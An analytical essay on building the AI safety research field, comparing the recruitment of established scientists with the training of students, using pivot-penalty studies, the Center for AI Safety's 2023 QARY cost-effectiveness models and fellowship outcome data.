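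### How long it takes to learn the field

Several employers in the first round said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions and was very pleased. If these employers are right, such people mostly lack introductions.

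A commenter who had run a small field-building organisation in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the field in weeks without far more individual mentoring than people get, and suspected those who said otherwise of having low standards. In his experience, people could easily learn a short summary of each school of thought and mistake that for understanding the disagreement. Another organiser, who runs educational programmes, had struggled with outside hires and said context mattered a lot. Kairos and Constellation report that advertisements for non-research jobs can draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the basic requirements. Those requirements include substantial knowledge of AI safety, so an employer willing to let hires learn this on the job would have a longer shortlist.

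The two sides disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Someone who negotiates with a ministry mainly needs to understand ministries. A research manager has to notice when a project has stopped being worth doing, and the employers interviewed disagreed about whether an outsider could do that. Someone setting a research agenda needs to know the field even better than a research manager does. No period of immersion would meet Yudkowsky's standard. He wrote in the MIRI essay that a core alignment researcher must be able to find the main difficulties without anyone pointing them out, and that he did not know how to teach this.

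A physicist could therefore probably start contributing to someone else's alignment project within months, but would need much longer to lead one. That is a problem because recruiters want senior scientists to lead projects, and few professors will agree to spend a year or two as somebody's assistant. Successif's 2023 list of obstacles included fear of losing autonomy in a more junior job.

### Routes for researchers

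Attending a conference requires the least commitment from a scientist. The first ILIAD conference brought more than 100 people to Berkeley for several days in 2024. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs workshops for machine-learning researchers and held one in New Orleans in December 2023, just before NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. A professor already travelling to NeurIPS could attend the workshop without committing to anything. Because attending requires so little, it is weak evidence of whether anyone later changed what they work on.

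Fellowships take a few months. PIBBSS was set up to pair researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and physics with alignment mentors, on the theory that people who study intelligent behaviour in nature have ideas that AI researchers lack. A commitment of a few months suits a postdoc between contracts better than a professor with a laboratory to run. The shortest version of Anthropic's residency would fit into a summer.

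Grants let academics work on AI safety without leaving their universities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. A professor who wins such a grant keeps tenure, colleagues and the freedom to publish, so most of the reasons for turning down a job offer don't apply. Much of the money will probably pay doctoral students and postdocs, so the grants also train junior people. However, an academic can describe existing work in the funder's terms and go back to it when the money runs out. Reviewers who know alignment well could catch some of this, but they are already short of time.

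The theoretical physicist Paul Riechers did move into AI safety. He had worked on computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. In 2024 he, the neuroscientist Adam Shai and three others applied it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by simple random processes with hidden internal states. The best possible predictor of such a sequence keeps updating the probability it assigns to each hidden state, and the theory gives every set of probabilities it can reach. For one process, plotting those sets as points in a triangle produces a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's internal activity after applying only a linear transformation.

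Riechers recognised a problem from his own field and used that field's tools on it, which is very close to what Wentworth hopes physicists will do. However, the models were tiny, and the researchers knew the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for human language. The result describes how a network represents what it has inferred and does not by itself make any system safer. Riechers and Shai went on to found a research organisation, Simplex, to develop the approach further.

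Neither of them followed Wentworth's recommendation to stay apart from the existing field. Shai did part of the work at PIBBSS, and Riechers was in MATS for some of it.

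## Retraining costs and the return on students

Scientists who move as far from their earlier work as Riechers did usually have less success with the new work. Hill, Yin and colleagues named this drop the "pivot penalty" in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024). Nature published the final version in 2025, with data on 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. In an editorial, summarised in Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Nature argued that science should reward people for exploring new fields.

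### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals they cited. For each new paper, they listed how often it cited each journal, then made the same list for the author's papers from the previous three years. They treated the two lists as vectors and defined the distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites only new journals scores 1. If an author used to cite two journals equally, and the new paper cites one of them and one new journal equally, the paper scores 0.5.

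The team counted a paper as a hit if it reached the top 5 per cent of citations for its field and year. The papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, and the most distant 2.2 per cent. Weaker researchers might move away from their earlier work more often, so the team also compared each person's papers with that person's other work. In that comparison, the closest papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and the most distant 1.8 points less likely. For a researcher with an average record, that means a hit rate of about 7 per cent for the closest papers and 3 per cent for the most distant.

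Readers in a new field may ignore an author they don't know, but this explains only part of the drop. When the same person published near and distant work in the same journal, the drop was about 28 per cent less steep. Investors, who have no stake in academic reputations, also valued the most distant patents 29 per cent lower than the closest ones.

Hill and colleagues also did not find that outsiders make up for a lower average impact with a better chance of a breakthrough. Papers far from a researcher's earlier work were even scarcer in the top 1 per cent and top 0.1 per cent. They tended to combine ideas in unusual ways but were poorly grounded in the combinations a field already relies on. A physicist entering alignment would probably need help with that grounding. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, suggests in Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* that institutions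 pair newcomers with established scholars and give them protected time, but AI safety has few established scholars to spare.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a parallel case, because many scientists moved quickly to an urgent subject. In 2020 the median distance from a scientist's earlier work was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for others. According to Physics World, the 83,000 COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but the further the scientists had moved, the less impact their papers had. Moving to an important new subject can therefore increase the impact of a scientist's work, though those who started closer to it do better.

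Hill and colleagues found the penalty at every career stage, and it was slightly larger in later ones. By contrast, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that older researchers had less to lose by branching out. Specialising more raised biomedical researchers' citations by about 25 per cent, but this reward shrank with experience. The evidence on retraining costs therefore gives little reason to prefer postdocs to professors.

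### What the penalty does not measure

The study compares scientists with their own earlier work and with other papers in the field. A scientist who normally produces hits 10 per cent of the time could lose half of them and still match the average paper. The study doesn't compare scientists with beginners, so it doesn't show whether a retrained physicist does better than a new doctoral student in alignment.

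The three-year window also means that this mainly measures the first few years after a move. Once a former physicist has published on alignment for three years, the next alignment paper counts as close to their recent work. Hill and colleagues found similar results when they used authors' entire earlier records, but this still does not track how one person's work recovers over a decade. Wang describes the disadvantage as applying "at least initially".

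Studies of whole careers give conflicting results. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes a study in which scientists whose early and late topics differed more tended to produce higher-impact work. However, the study would miss people who changed field, failed and left science, because they would have no late work. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that frequent switching in the first 12 years of a career was associated with fewer papers and fewer citations, while later switching was associated with more papers but fewer citations per paper.

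Some of the disagreement comes from treating moves to nearby topics and moves to distant ones alike. Yang, Ke and colleagues found in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) that scientists who often switched between closely related topics received up to 19 per cent more citations per later paper. They also found that successful scientists switch less, so simple comparisons make switching look worse than it is. For a machine-learning researcher, safety can be a nearby topic, so the people Hendrycks wants should lose less by moving than Wentworth's physicists.

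Switching may also look better if the aim is originality. A 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists by a different Yang, summarised in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), linked more topic switching with a 39 per cent higher chance of a disruptive paper. A paper counts as disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. But *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects that measure.

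Citations are a poor measure of the value of safety research. A company may keep a useful test of a model internal, and much alignment work appears on forums. If Wentworth is right that the field rewards easy problems, citations will also understate the value of a physicist's work on a hard one.

The papers in the main analysis date from 1970 to 2015, and the penalty may have changed since AI models made unfamiliar subjects easier to learn. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that the average distance senior authors moved between subjects rose by about 15 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the distance for junior authors stayed much the same. This increase does not show whether the penalty for senior scientists has fallen.

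### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of how much research various field-building programmes produce per dollar. The models are now dated, and most of their inputs were first guesses by staff and practitioners, but they are still useful because they set out the assumptions on which the choice between students and professionals depends.

The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns models that fail on inputs designed to fool them. The formula for one participant is:

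QARYs = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) d*t*

Here *e* is a weight for the person's role and *a* is their ability. At each point over the next 60 years, *h* is the amount of research they do, *r* is its relevance, *p* is their productivity relative to their peak, *d* is the value of research done then relative to research done today, and *s* is the chance that they are still in AI. The benefit of a programme is this total minus what the same people would have produced without it.

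A professor has the weight of ten research scientists, and a doctoral student or engineer has a tenth the weight of one. Students' average weight rises to about 0.67 after graduation because some become scientists or professors.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
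| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 340 |
| Research prize for professionals | $65,000 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| One scientist, funded for a year | $500,000 | 170 |
| One doctoral student, funded for five years | $250,000 | 35 |

The social event appears 85 times as cost-effective as the best student programme, but the event and the prize slightly influence many people who keep their jobs, which is very different from recruiting a scientist. The event cost about $15 a head, and its estimate is based on attendees afterwards shifting their research very slightly towards safety. The prize was for work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and can later trigger. Its estimate is based on researchers moving 2 per cent of their later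 work to the subject. Such small shifts would be hard to check, and a funder cannot spend millions of dollars on an event this cheap.

The last two rows are closer to the choice between a scientist and a student. Readers who asked how one year of a scientist's time could produce 84 QARYs were told that the model assumed someone ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, which gives 100 before small deductions for timing and productivity. For the student, the rough calculation is 100 × 0.1 for the role × 0.5 for productivity × 5 years × 0.5 for delay, or 12.5, and more exact inputs reduce it to between 8 and 9. One reader could not find the tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting appeared to be 1.

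The scientist's fivefold advantage comes mostly from the assumption that the student is less productive and does the work later. The weights for their roles make little difference, because the scientist counts for ten times as much as the student each year but also costs ten times as much. Both calculations end when the funding does, so they leave out the student's career after the doctorate. They also leave out retraining, since they assume the scientist is ten times as able as average from the first day.

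### The research discount rate

In the models, research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. The Center argued that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence over a topic's direction.

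Adjusting for delay, productivity and people leaving AI lowers the estimated return on student programmes most. Before these adjustments, undergraduate stipends produced an estimated 18,000 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million and the trojan prize 5,500. Afterwards, the estimates were 340 for the stipends and 390 for the prize.

A lower rate, or even a negative one, could be reasonable if the best safety work needs more advanced models or better concepts than researchers have today. The Center replied that work on current systems would largely carry over to later ones based on language models.

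### A worked comparison

In an illustrative example, a scientist retrains for a year and then does safety research in years 1 to 10. An undergraduate completes a doctorate, starts research in year 8, and works for 30 years. Each produces one unit of research a year, and a unit produced in year *t* is worth (1 − *r*)ᵗ today, where *r* is the discount rate. The table also includes a scientist who produces half as much because of the pivot penalty, and a student who starts research next year.

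| Person | Value at 0% | Value at 7% | Value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, years 1 to 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Scientist at half output | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Student, years 8 to 37 | 30 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Student, years 1 to 30 | 30 | 11.8 | 4.0 |

Without a penalty, the scientist and the later-starting student have about the same total discounted output at a discount rate of 7 per cent. If the scientist's output is halved, the totals are equal at about 13 per cent. Halving output for all ten years is probably too harsh if the penalty mostly affects the first few. If the penalty lasts three years, the scientist's discounted total at 20 per cent is 2.6.

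The student's starting date matters more than the penalty. At 20 per cent, a student who starts in year 4 is worth slightly more than a scientist at half output. Kairos estimates that its strongest participants need only five to nine months, which would put them in the bottom row of the table, ahead even of a scientist who loses nothing by switching. But someone who expects AI to take over most safety research after year 10 would favour the scientist over a student who first takes a doctorate, because the student would have three years of useful work and the scientist ten, even before discounting.

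These figures leave out the cost of finding a scientist who will come. Suppose it costs $100,000 to produce one working researcher through the student route, including money spent on students who leave. At a 20 per cent rate, $1 million buys 8.4 units from students who start in year 8. Suppose approaching, training and trying out one scientist costs $50,000. If one in four stays, each success costs $200,000 and $1 million buys 8.9 units at half output, slightly more than from students. If only one in ten stays, $1 million buys 3.6 units.

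These cost assumptions may favor the scientists. At Anthropic's rates, two months' pay for a resident would exceed the $50,000 assumed here, although residents produce research during that time. MATS budgeted $27,000 per fellow for stipend and computing over 12 weeks in summer 2026, plus housing, meals and travel.

### The case for students

Students give up less than established scientists when they change direction. When a professor leaves physics, only a few people may be able to continue the research. The QARY models count that loss as zero because they include only research relevant to safety. A student has not yet built anything comparable, and may have 30 or 40 years to use what they learn.

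Students who change field early also face only a small disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university. More than a third of applicants applied in a different subject from their previous degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 per cent. Students who changed field took longer to graduate, but published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. Having a referee in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, though in the main analysis this could have been due to chance.

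Younger scientists may also be more willing to replace established ideas. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes a study in which younger scientists produced more disruptive work, while older scientists became better at connecting work that nobody had linked before. That favours students if alignment needs people without old habits. But Wentworth wants people who can recognise an old problem in a new setting, and older scientists seem to be better at that.

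Many people now in the field first became involved as students. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four main influences on their careers, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing.

Asya also collected individual stories. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to study machine learning, paused his doctorate, joined MATS in 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. This took about eight years, as long as it took the student in the worked example. Others were faster. One student met a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, at a Harvard group's retreat, then took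 time off university to work at Redwood and stayed.

The survey is good evidence that student recruitment can work, but weaker evidence that it works better than recruiting scientists. Asya's team funds many of the programmes that respondents named, and the sample included promising people at the start of their careers. The field had also spent years recruiting students and offered experienced scientists much less, so most of its members would have come through student programmes even if scientists were just as easy to recruit.

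Most fellows stay in the field. MATS reported in 2026 that it had trained 446 people, that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 per cent had co-founded organisations. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also puts retention at around 80 per cent for alumni of nine fellowships, but it relies on LinkedIn profiles and quick personal judgements. It estimates that about 4.5 per cent had gone to work outside safety teams at leading AI companies. Many of these fellows were not undergraduates, so the figures describe the later part of the student pipeline better than its beginning.

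Fellows report gaining credentials as well as skills. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with useful contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to respond, so it treated the results as an upper bound.

None of these figures includes a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place, so they don't show how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS has resisted choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest candidates. Following up rejected applicants would allow a comparison while still letting mentors choose the strongest. Kidd also says MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster. At a 20 per cent discount rate, starting the same career a year earlier raises its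 value by a quarter, so a programme can be worthwhile even if every fellow would eventually have entered the field.

Successful university groups can produce researchers cheaply. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in what they call an outlier year. If the group had cost $350,000, the Center's assumption for an expensive group, each placement would have cost at most about $23,000. Kairos has since raised $50 million to expand its work, but the shortage of supervisors limits how many of the extra students the field could train.
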